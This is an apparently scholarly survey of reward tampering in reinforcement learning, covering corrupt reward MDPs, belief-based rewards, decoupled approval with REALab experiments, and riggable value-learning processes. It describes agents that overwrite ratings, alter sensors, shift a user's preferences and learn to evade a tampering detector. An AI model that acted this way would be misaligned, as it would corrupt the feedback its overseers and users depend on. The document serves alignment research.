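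Hibbard's agent likewise learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. In one of his two worked examples, the environment contains a variable that we can picture as an on/off switch. The switch is set randomly every fourth step and otherwise stays as it was. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. It sees the switch through a display, which it can override. If it watches the display, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, averaging 0.875. If it keeps overriding the display, it guesses every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the display alone.

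This only works if the agent's model distinguishes the switch from the display. Hibbard's agent can learn the difference by overriding the display for a step or two and then stopping. The display then returns to its earlier setting, so something else must have stored it.

Everitt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the gridworld, where the agent sees the board clearly at first and a corrupted view can later be restored. To predict future images well, the agent's model has to keep track of the real diamonds even while pictures cover the lens. This reasoning seems to fail if the pictures are permanent, because no later image would depend on the real diamonds, and training a model only to predict images would not teach it to track them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the reward function should give reward only when it is clear that the task is done, so that the agent has a reason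 to keep its view clear.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has examples rather than a general proof. He also notes that the incentive to keep observing disappears in a deterministic world. Once the agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can predict everything without observing, so it loses nothing by deceiving its own sensors. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* offers a more general treatment of agents that don't observe their reward. In its setting, the agent can run an experiment at any moment to estimate the reward, though the experiment may have drawbacks. The paper includes a regret bound, a limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best policy.

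Designers also have to tell the agent which part of its model matters before they know what the model will look like. Hibbard imagines a utility function that returns 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The agent would have to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. If nothing fits, or several things do, the function may not work. Hibbard (2013) accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the model must also be accurate. He replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, and gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

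*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility function of this kind must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model does. Rewarding beliefs is therefore a compact way of rewarding histories. Everitt and colleagues add that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can. They don't say which is easier to design or train.

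### When the model changes

Different predictive models may encode the same belief state as different numbers. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaces the first model with the second, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world has not changed.

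The same time inconsistency arises with changing reward functions, and an agent can respond in the same two ways. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model, and so resist training that could make the model more accurate. It could also accept the new model if its reward function changed to match. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to influence future models.

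This second result from Everitt and colleagues requires a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent must also plan as if its later selves won't treat their new models as evidence about the world. Even then, the reward function has to interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent can game it by entering states that the function scores too highly.

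### Tampering with one's own beliefs

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might get the most reward by changing those beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would let people believe the world was perfect, and such an agent might seem to have every reason to plug itself in.

Everitt and colleagues answered this worry in their 2019 draft. Their agents choose between plans using their current beliefs about what will happen. An agent that considers deluding itself predicts a future in which it is deluded and the goal area is empty, and it gives that future a low score. They support this with a diagram in which the agent can alter its own memory. The memory affects later rewards only through the agent's next action, so the agent gains only by making its memory more informative.

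This analysis is informal. A causal influence diagram already represents an agent's beliefs about its environment, so a full treatment would have to put the diagram inside itself. Everitt and colleagues instead use memory as a stand-in. They say the question may be subtler for agents that learn without a model of the world.

A footnote in the draft describes an agent that would tamper with its beliefs. It predicts its own future mental states, and assigns rewards to those, instead of predicting future states of the world. The algorithm for belief-based rewards in the 2021 paper looks much like this, because it predicts future belief states $B_i$ and maximises

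$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(B_i; \Theta_t)\right].$$

The 2019 defence therefore doesn't carry over automatically. The result about TI-ignoring agents partly addresses this problem, because $B_i$ is the belief that the agent's present model would produce from its future actions and observations. Those actions include sticking pictures on the lens, so with a good model, the resulting belief would be that the diamonds aren't real.

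But the result covers only the model that forms the beliefs. Suppose a program learned from experience to predict what its memory would contain, and its reward depended on those contents. It could raise its predicted reward by sticking pictures on its lens and deleting the record of doing so. The 2021 diagram has no node for a memory that the agent can edit, so it can't rule this out. Belief-based reward is safe from this kind of tampering only if "future belief" means what the present model would conclude from the true record.

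The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. Programs that plan with a learned model of the world often find policies that exploit the model's errors to earn a high predicted reward but fail in reality. Everitt and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their claim, which treats the model and the policy search together as one agent. If only the policy search is the agent, the model is part of its environment, and the search may well have an incentive to exploit the model. They expect this failure to be relatively benign because it usually makes the whole system ineffective.

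### A picture in front of the camera

Suppose the agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of its camera without touching the lens. The camera accurately records what is there, and the reward function scores the image as designed. The agent can therefore be described as gaming a function that rewards images of diamonds without checking whether the diamonds are real. But the picture has also changed the relation between the board and the image, as gluing it to the lens would, so the agent can also be described as tampering.

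In their 2019 draft, Everitt and colleagues accept that input tampering can be seen as a special case of gaming. As with the reward function, the boundary depends on which influences on the camera the designers consider appropriate.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Rewarding beliefs should work against the picture wherever the agent puts it, provided that the model can distinguish pictures from diamonds. It wouldn't help with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent found that it could score more by circling through the same few targets than by finishing the race, because the agent could have a perfect model of where the boat was and still do this. One practical test is whether the trick would still earn reward if the reward function received the true state of the world. Circling in CoastRunners would still earn points under those conditions, whereas the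 picture would earn nothing.

A person who judges an agent's work can also mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what the evaluator believes about the system's behaviour and interpreting the feedback accordingly. Praise for the picture could then count as evidence that the evaluator wants diamonds, but not that the agent delivered one.

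By the same test, the film assistant is the same kind of case as the boat. If it has turned the viewer into a fan of thrillers, an accurate model of her will show that she likes thrillers, and the assistant will still collect its reward. A reward based on accurate beliefs would remove the gain if the assistant had instead falsified its record of what she had watched.

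## Corrupting the feedback an agent learns from

The remedies so far give the agent a reward function it can use to evaluate situations that haven't happened. Many agents don't have such a function and learn instead from feedback that arrives after they act, such as a sensor reading or a supervisor's rating. By then, the action may have affected the feedback.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a corrupt reward Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra part:

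$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle.$$

The first three symbols stand for finite sets of states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1, and $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ is what the intended reward function would give in state $s$. The extra part is the corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward into the number the agent observes:

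$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. In the shower, the corruption function $C_s$ turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. Elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged. The boat in CoastRunners fits the same model; there, the corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop where the boat circles. The model therefore doesn't distinguish gaming from tampering. It is used to study only whether an agent can do well by the true reward when the rewards it sees may be wrong.

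### Why no agent can solve the general problem

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its world would get. Because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, they use its worst-case regret over all the worlds it might face. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

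The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$, and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel out, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. Suppose that over $t$ steps in the original world, the best policy earns a true reward of $M$, the worst earns $m$, and the agent earns $G$. In the mirror world, the agent earns $t - G$ and the best policy earns $t - m$. The agent's regret is $M - G$ in the original world and $G - m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the theorem.

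This means that the robot's reward in the shower may be an error, but it may instead be that the reward for baking cakes is the error and the robot should be in the shower. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. Any method that works must therefore assume something about the corruption.

They assume that the designers can make some states safe, for example by bringing the agent back to the lab, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. These assumptions don't guarantee good performance, even for an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as its target. Suppose there are ten risky states and two are corrupt. The agent explores them all and settles in the one that looks best. That state may be the worst of the ten, while the one that looks worst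 is the best. The agent can't find out, because its only evidence about each state comes from being in that state. In the worst case it loses 0.9 out of a possible 1 at every step, as much as an agent that just maximises the observed reward.

### Learning about one state from another

The robot could do better by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another state.

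In one example, there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 (if the second state is corrupt), or both 1 (if the first is). An agent with decoupled feedback can check both rewards from each state. If both states give the answer "0 and 1", that answer must be right, because if it were wrong, both states would be corrupt.

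An agent that can travel between all the states can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. At most $q$ observations can be wrong, so with more than $2q$ the majority is right. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only when there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues think that learning from careful human evaluations in the lab can realistically meet it, and so can learning from stories, because a story can describe any situation from anywhere. Learning from a person's behaviour is a borderline case, because the behaviour mostly reveals what the person wants near the current state. They construct an assistance game in which the machine misreads the person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes being in that state, and stays there.

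The majority vote works when errors depend on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but a person with a mistaken opinion will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent asks. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can't distinguish a world where every state is corrupt in a consistent way from a world with no corruption, and suggest analysing human misjudgement under different assumptions.

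An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can still avoid aiming for the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent explores every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with several goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged about the same observed reward and a true reward of about 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. The method relies on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

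Other work assumes a limit on how much of the data is corrupt. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) cites earlier models in which an attacker with a finite budget falsifies the rewards in a small fraction of rounds, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples is corrupt. Such limits make sense for an outside attacker or for data collected before training, but they are harder to justify when the agent causes the corruption, because an agent that gains by tampering will learn to do it more often.

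### From rewards to feedback in general

A supervisor can also answer questions, for example about whether some action would be a good idea. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, therefore extend the model to a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. In state $S_t$, the agent takes an action and also submits a query $K_t$. The true feedback is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$. Meanwhile the action moves the world to state $S_{t+1}$, and a corruption function $c$ turns the true feedback into what the agent receives:

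$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

Ordinary reward is the special case in which the query is always the action just taken and the feedback is its reward. Because $c$ depends on the state after the action, an action can corrupt its own feedback.

The model covers both a damaged sensor and a manipulated supervisor because $c$ records only how the feedback changes, not why. Suppose a personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and learns from the answers. The assistant could overwrite the file that holds her ratings or gradually make her easier to please. Either way, a true rating of 3 might reach the learning algorithm as a 10.

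But the true rating means something different in the two cases. If the assistant overwrites the file, the true rating is the one the user gave. If it changes the user's preferences, she may sincerely give a 10, and the 3 is what she would have given if the assistant hadn't changed them. The designers have to decide to count her original preferences rather than her new ones, just as they have to decide which influences on a reward function are acceptable. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of their work online, one reader was uneasy about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is.

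### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a way to learn from corruptible feedback. It builds on Paul Christiano's idea of having the supervisor say how good each action would be, including its long-term consequences. The agent then only has to pick the action with the highest approval at each step, so the designers can set its discount factor to 0. This removes the agent's reason to create opportunities for tampering later.

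It doesn't stop an action from corrupting its own feedback. If the assistant overwrites the ratings file, the file already shows full marks by the time the algorithm reads it. The agent could ask for approval before each action, but then someone would have to answer before it could do anything. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy.
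2. It draws a query $k$ from the same policy, independently of $a$.
3. It carries out $a$, which moves the world to state $s'$.
4. It receives the supervisor's approval of $k$, possibly corrupted by the effects of $a$.
5. The algorithm uses this feedback to make $k$ more or less likely in future. It doesn't reinforce $a$.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if the corruption adds some amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the new state but not on the query, as when the agent presses a button that raises every score by 10. The agent then receives $\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to $\tilde{d}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$. The gradient is the direction that makes $k$ more likely, so the policy moves further that way when the feedback is higher. The average change is proportional to

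$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The corruption term splits into a product because $c_{s'}$ depends on the action, and the agent drew the query independently of the action. The second factor of that product is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

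The probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1, so no change to the policy can make all of them more likely. A bonus that applies equally to every query therefore leaves the expected update the same as with uncorrupted feedback. In ordinary approval training, the query is the action, so the corruption and the gradient depend on the same random draw. The expectation of their product then doesn't factor into separate expectations, and the corruption can change the expected update.

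### A choice between two actions

Suppose an assistant can either help its user, which has a true approval of 1, or edit its ratings, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. In ordinary approval training, it receives 1 for helping and 10 for editing, so it learns to edit. With decoupled approval there are four possibilities:

| Action taken | Query | True approval | Feedback received |
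|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 1 | 1 |
| Help | Edit | 0 | 0 |
| Edit | Help | 1 | 11 |
| Edit | Edit | 0 | 10 |

If the assistant chooses each option half the time, queries about helping receive an average of 6 and queries about editing an average of 5. The difference is 1, the same as the true difference. If it edits 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9, and the difference is still 1.

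The same thing happens in the policy gradient. Let a single parameter represent the log-odds of helping. When both options are equally likely, the gradient is $+\tfrac12$ for helping and $-\tfrac12$ for editing. Ordinary approval training changes the parameter by an average of

$$\tfrac12\left(1 \times \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(10 \times -\tfrac12\right) = -2.25$$

times the step size, so the assistant edits more. For decoupled approval, the average over the four rows is $+0.25$, exactly what honest feedback would give. Individual updates can still go the wrong way, as in the last row, so tampering makes the learning noisier.

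Uesato and colleagues use the same payoffs to show how easily the protection can break down. They also built a version of decoupled approval for Q-learning, and found that drawing the query and the action independently wasn't enough, because the policy influences both and changes during training. In periods when the policy favours editing, the assistant edits more and also asks more about editing. Queries about editing therefore tend to coincide with inflated feedback, even though they don't cause it. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely makes. They ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The learner favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and none with ordinary approval.

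Causal analyses of incentives can miss this kind of tampering. A diagram of a single step would have no path from the query to the corruption, yet the uncorrected algorithm usually learned to tamper. Both versions of the algorithm received the same kind of feedback, so they behaved differently only because they learned from it differently.

### Feedback made of blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to test agents that can physically interfere with their feedback. It stores feedback in objects called registers. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, each register consists of an offset block and a base block, and the distance between them represents a number. Moving the offset block corrupts the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every later reading too.

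In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The approval came from a neural network that Uesato and colleagues trained on the true rewards, with no penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, and those using standard reinforcement learning trained for three times as long.

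| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure rewards, for reference | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
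| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Approval and short-sighted training produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning, even without decoupling. The ordinary approval agents didn't seek out registers, but if they came across one while gathering apples, they threw or carried it to raise their score. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. With policy gradients, the rate fell to that of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably did so by accident. Each agent's results average only two training runs, but tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between runs for every agent except the standard reinforcement learning one.

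The tampering detector was a network that predicted whether the agent was tampering, with a penalty if it was. It ended the episode when the predicted probability of tampering was above 50%. The detector caught all tampering by a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

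The benefit of decoupling varied with the task. In a simpler task with a supervising network trained to avoid tampering, standard reinforcement learning tampered in 68% of episodes, but no approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in more than 3%. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random decision problems, with corruption larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradients achieved at least 80% of the supervisor's true return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in only 35%.

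### When the corruption depends on the query

The proof assumes that corruption affects every query equally. If the film assistant puts its viewer in a good mood, she may rate every film a little higher, and the effect cancels out. But if it gives her a taste for thrillers, she will rate thrillers in particular higher. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the feedback for queries about itself, as serving thrillers does here.

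In the two-action example, suppose editing adds 10 only to feedback about editing, and the assistant edits with probability $p$. Queries about editing then receive an average of $10p$, while queries about helping always receive 1. Training discourages editing if the assistant does it less than 10% of the time, and encourages it if the assistant does it more often than that. So the method still works, though less well, if tampering is rare at the start, but fails if it is common.

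Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a guarantee would still hold with high probability if self-aggrandising actions were rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. Their experiments offer some support, because REALab doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption either. The film assistant is a harder case because recommending a thriller is an ordinary action that it might take every evening, while an untrained agent may almost never overwrite a file.

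The feedback also has to be a score that still makes sense after a shift. Adding a constant to every approval score preserves their order, but adding it to a number that stands for an action changes which action it represents. When Uesato and colleagues used the registers to store a demonstrator's action for the agent to imitate, performance fell to about a half or a quarter of its usual level, depending on the algorithm.

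### When the supervisor can't see far enough ahead

A decoupled approval agent does no long-term planning, so the supervisor has to do it. *MONA* (2025), which combines short-sighted training with a similar form of approval, describes the approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. If the supervisor underestimates an action that pays off later, the agent will perform worse but will have no new reason to tamper. The method fails if the supervisor approves of an action that leads to tampering.

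Rohin Shah, who reviewed the method in his *Alignment Newsletter*, considers this a fairly weak requirement. If the assistant asks about overwriting its ratings file, the supervisor only has to notice that this wouldn't make it a better assistant. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise the overwriting as tampering or penalise it.

This is easy for a file but harder for a film, because a viewer can't judge a recommendation properly without foreseeing what a year of thrillers would do to her taste. Uesato and colleagues concede that decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder, since the supervisor has to judge actions the agent never took. They suggest having the trained agent help the supervisor, or having systems debate in front of the supervisor. Their experiments test neither the difficulty nor these remedies, because their supervising network had already learned the long-term value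 of each action from the true rewards.

### When the change is permanent

Shah's main objection is that REALab resets after every episode, which puts the blocks back where they were. In the real world, an agent that rewrites its reward program may never get accurate feedback again. Not reinforcing the action afterwards does little good if the damage is already done. He thinks the method is probably adequate if each act of tampering does little harm, but not if even one is unacceptable. He adds that a more advanced system might predict the consequences of tampering without trying it, in which case removing the incentive might prevent tampering altogether.

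If a supervisor becomes permanently more generous, every later score rises by the same amount and the effect still cancels out. If her preference shifts permanently towards thrillers, the method fails to recover her original taste. All her later answers will favour thrillers, whatever the assistant does and whichever film it asks about, so cross-checking them won't reveal the change. The assistant gets no credit for approval that arrives at later steps, so it has no long-term reason to change her taste. But once her taste has begun to change, her feedback will lead the assistant to serve more thrillers, which may change her taste further.

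Uesato and colleagues recommend combining decoupled approval with tampering detection, so that training penalises the tampering the detector catches and at least doesn't reward the rest. They also suggest testing a trained system for tampering before deploying it. In REALab, they could check for tampering by comparing the number in the register with the number they had written to it. The same check for the viewer would compare her ratings with the ones she would have given if the assistant had never changed her taste, and nobody has a record of those.

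## Learning processes that the learner can steer

Decoupled approval corrects the scores an agent trains on. A value learner also uses feedback to infer which reward function it should maximise, and before it acts, it may be able to predict what it will infer. Suppose the film assistant can predict that its viewer will ask for silent films if consulted today, but for thrillers if consulted after a month of thrillers. It can then influence which preference it learns by choosing when to ask, without falsifying any answer.

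### Judging by present values or by future ones

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed agents that learn and maximise an unknown utility function, provided that the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Such an agent scores each future it might bring about by the utility functions that the evidence in that future would support, rather than by its current values.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on this proposal, illustrates the reason with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone thinks its customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and can find out which by giving up a little utility. Both destinations have equal value under its present utility function, so finding out would be a waste. The drone will find out only if it judges the delivery by the utility function it will have after learning where the customer is.

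This is the opposite of current-reward-function optimisation, which scores every future by the function in place now. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how each approach can fail. Its example is an agent that gives equal probability to two moral views, one that it should bake cakes and the other that it should kill people. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask its programmer which view is correct.

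Suppose the agent judges by its present values, which give half a point for each cake and half a point for each death. If it asks, it will end up making one cake (0.5) or causing three deaths (1.5), for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it judges by its future values instead, asking leads to one cake worth 1 or three deaths worth 3. The average is 2, which is more than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so it asks.

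Now suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So the agent avoids the question, even though it judges by its future values. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have schemed to get the answer, and given up some utility to do so.

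The trouble is that the agent's values stay evenly split although it already knows the answer. A Bayesian agent can't do this with facts, because its present probability for a fact always equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have after looking. Armstrong requires the same of values, and calls the condition conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

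$$\mathbb{E}[P(u \text{ is correct} \mid a)] = P(u \text{ is correct}).$$

An agent that meets this condition can expect to learn, but it can't expect to move in a particular direction.

Armstrong also found a gap in the condition. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of the other, and will learn which is easy before it acts. Without moral guidance, it will make three of the easy option, for an expected value of 1.5. If it expects a reliable source to say that the hard option is the moral one, it expects that asking would lead it to make one of that option, for a value of 1, so it prefers not to ask. The condition still holds, because cake and death are equally likely to be right whether or not the agent asks. But asking changes the probability that cake is right given that cake is easy. Armstrong therefore strengthens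 the condition to hold given any fact, but admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

He does construct a simpler agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, it receives a constant that makes up for any expected difference between them, so it gains nothing by blocking or speeding up the switch. However, it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

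### Forbidding actions that shift the expected lesson

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) turns the conservation condition into a constraint on actions. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function over states of the world, and tries to maximise that function.

This doesn't help by itself. In one of their examples, a chess agent can bring about a neutral outcome or a loss, and can also make its reward sensor report whatever it likes. It considers two utility functions:

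| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral outcome | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses and sets its sensor to 1, only $u_2$ fits the evidence. The agent becomes certain that $u_2$ is correct and that its loss is worth 1. A neutral outcome would have been worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this kind always values an action at its expected observed reward, exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does.

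Their constraint compares two of the agent's predictions. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, allowing for any tampering. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the correct reward for that state, given the agent's uncertainty about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state the action could lead to. In a lost game with the sensor set to 1, $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1 but $C(1 \mid s)$ is only 1/3, so the constraint forbids this. When the two do agree, the agent can use $C(r \mid s)$ in place of $B(r \mid s)$ to average over the rewards it might see. Its expected belief about each utility function then equals the prior:

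$$\sum_r C(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = C(u).$$

The agent now values a loss at $\tfrac23(-1) + \tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so it prefers the neutral outcome. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the rule with the example of looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. Opening the door while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would break the rule.

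The constraint is attractive because the designers don't have to list the ways of tampering, or recognise tampering in the agent's internal representation of the world. But they must supply a prior over utility functions that is consistent with the agent's reward predictions. They can derive it from a few states in which they know the sensor works. In a toy model with 20 states and 10 utility functions, two such states were enough. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

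The results cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The constraint also depends only on the overall probability of each reward. Suppose the two utility functions in the chess example were equally likely, and the agent lost with a sensor that reversed the sign of every reward. It would still expect rewards of 1 and −1 with equal probability, so the action would satisfy the constraint, but the agent would then learn the wrong function. The agent gains nothing from this in a single step, and Everitt and Hutter assume that it won't tamper without a reason.

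### Defining a learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act many times and learn their reward function along the way. After $n$ actions and observations, the agent has a complete history $h_n = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_no_n$. A reward function $R$ here assigns one number to the whole history. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$.

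The agent has a prior $\xi$ over the environments $\mu$ that it might be in, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R(h_n).$$

In the inner sum, the history determines both which reward function applies and how much reward that function assigns. The agent can therefore score higher either by performing well under some reward function or by producing a history that selects one with higher rewards.

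The definition is deliberately broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an informal summary of the work, gives the example of an AI system whose goal depends on which side of a coin is showing. This rule counts as a learning process even if the system can turn the coin over.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change its expected outcome. To define this, Armstrong and colleagues average reward functions in the same way as numbers, so that an even mix of two functions pays half of what each would pay. Let

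$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$$

be the average reward function after a complete history. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expectation

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only reveals facts about the environment that the agent can't change. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, such that

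$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The agent's actions may affect how much it finds out, but not what there is to find out. (*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" differently, for settings where a person's own reward function develops as it would have done naturally, whatever the AI system does.)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent's expected future belief about its environment equals its present belief. Averaging over the complete histories that $\pi$ could produce from $h_m$ therefore gives

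$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[P(R \mid h_n, \rho) \mid h_m] = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The policy $\pi$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no policy can change the expected outcome.

### A child asks which career to value

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child wants to know whether to value becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks either the mother or the father and adopts that parent's answer. Banking is the easier goal. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

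The child's learning rule stays the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

| Child's prior belief | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
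| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child is in one of two worlds, each with a different correct career. The child can find out which world it is by asking either parent.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But it can still be influenced. Suppose the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine. If the process were uninfluenceable, the chance that banking is correct in this world would be the same whichever parent the child asked. When the mother answers "banker", the child becomes certain of banking, although it can't tell whether it is in this world or the one where both parents favour banking. Banking must therefore be certain in both worlds. By the same reasoning, when the father answers "doctor",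 medicine must be certain in the world where the parents disagree. Banking and medicine can't both be certain in that world, so the child's choice of parent must partly decide the answer.

If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this isn't really a learning process. The agent that knows the answer will be "cake" is in the same position.

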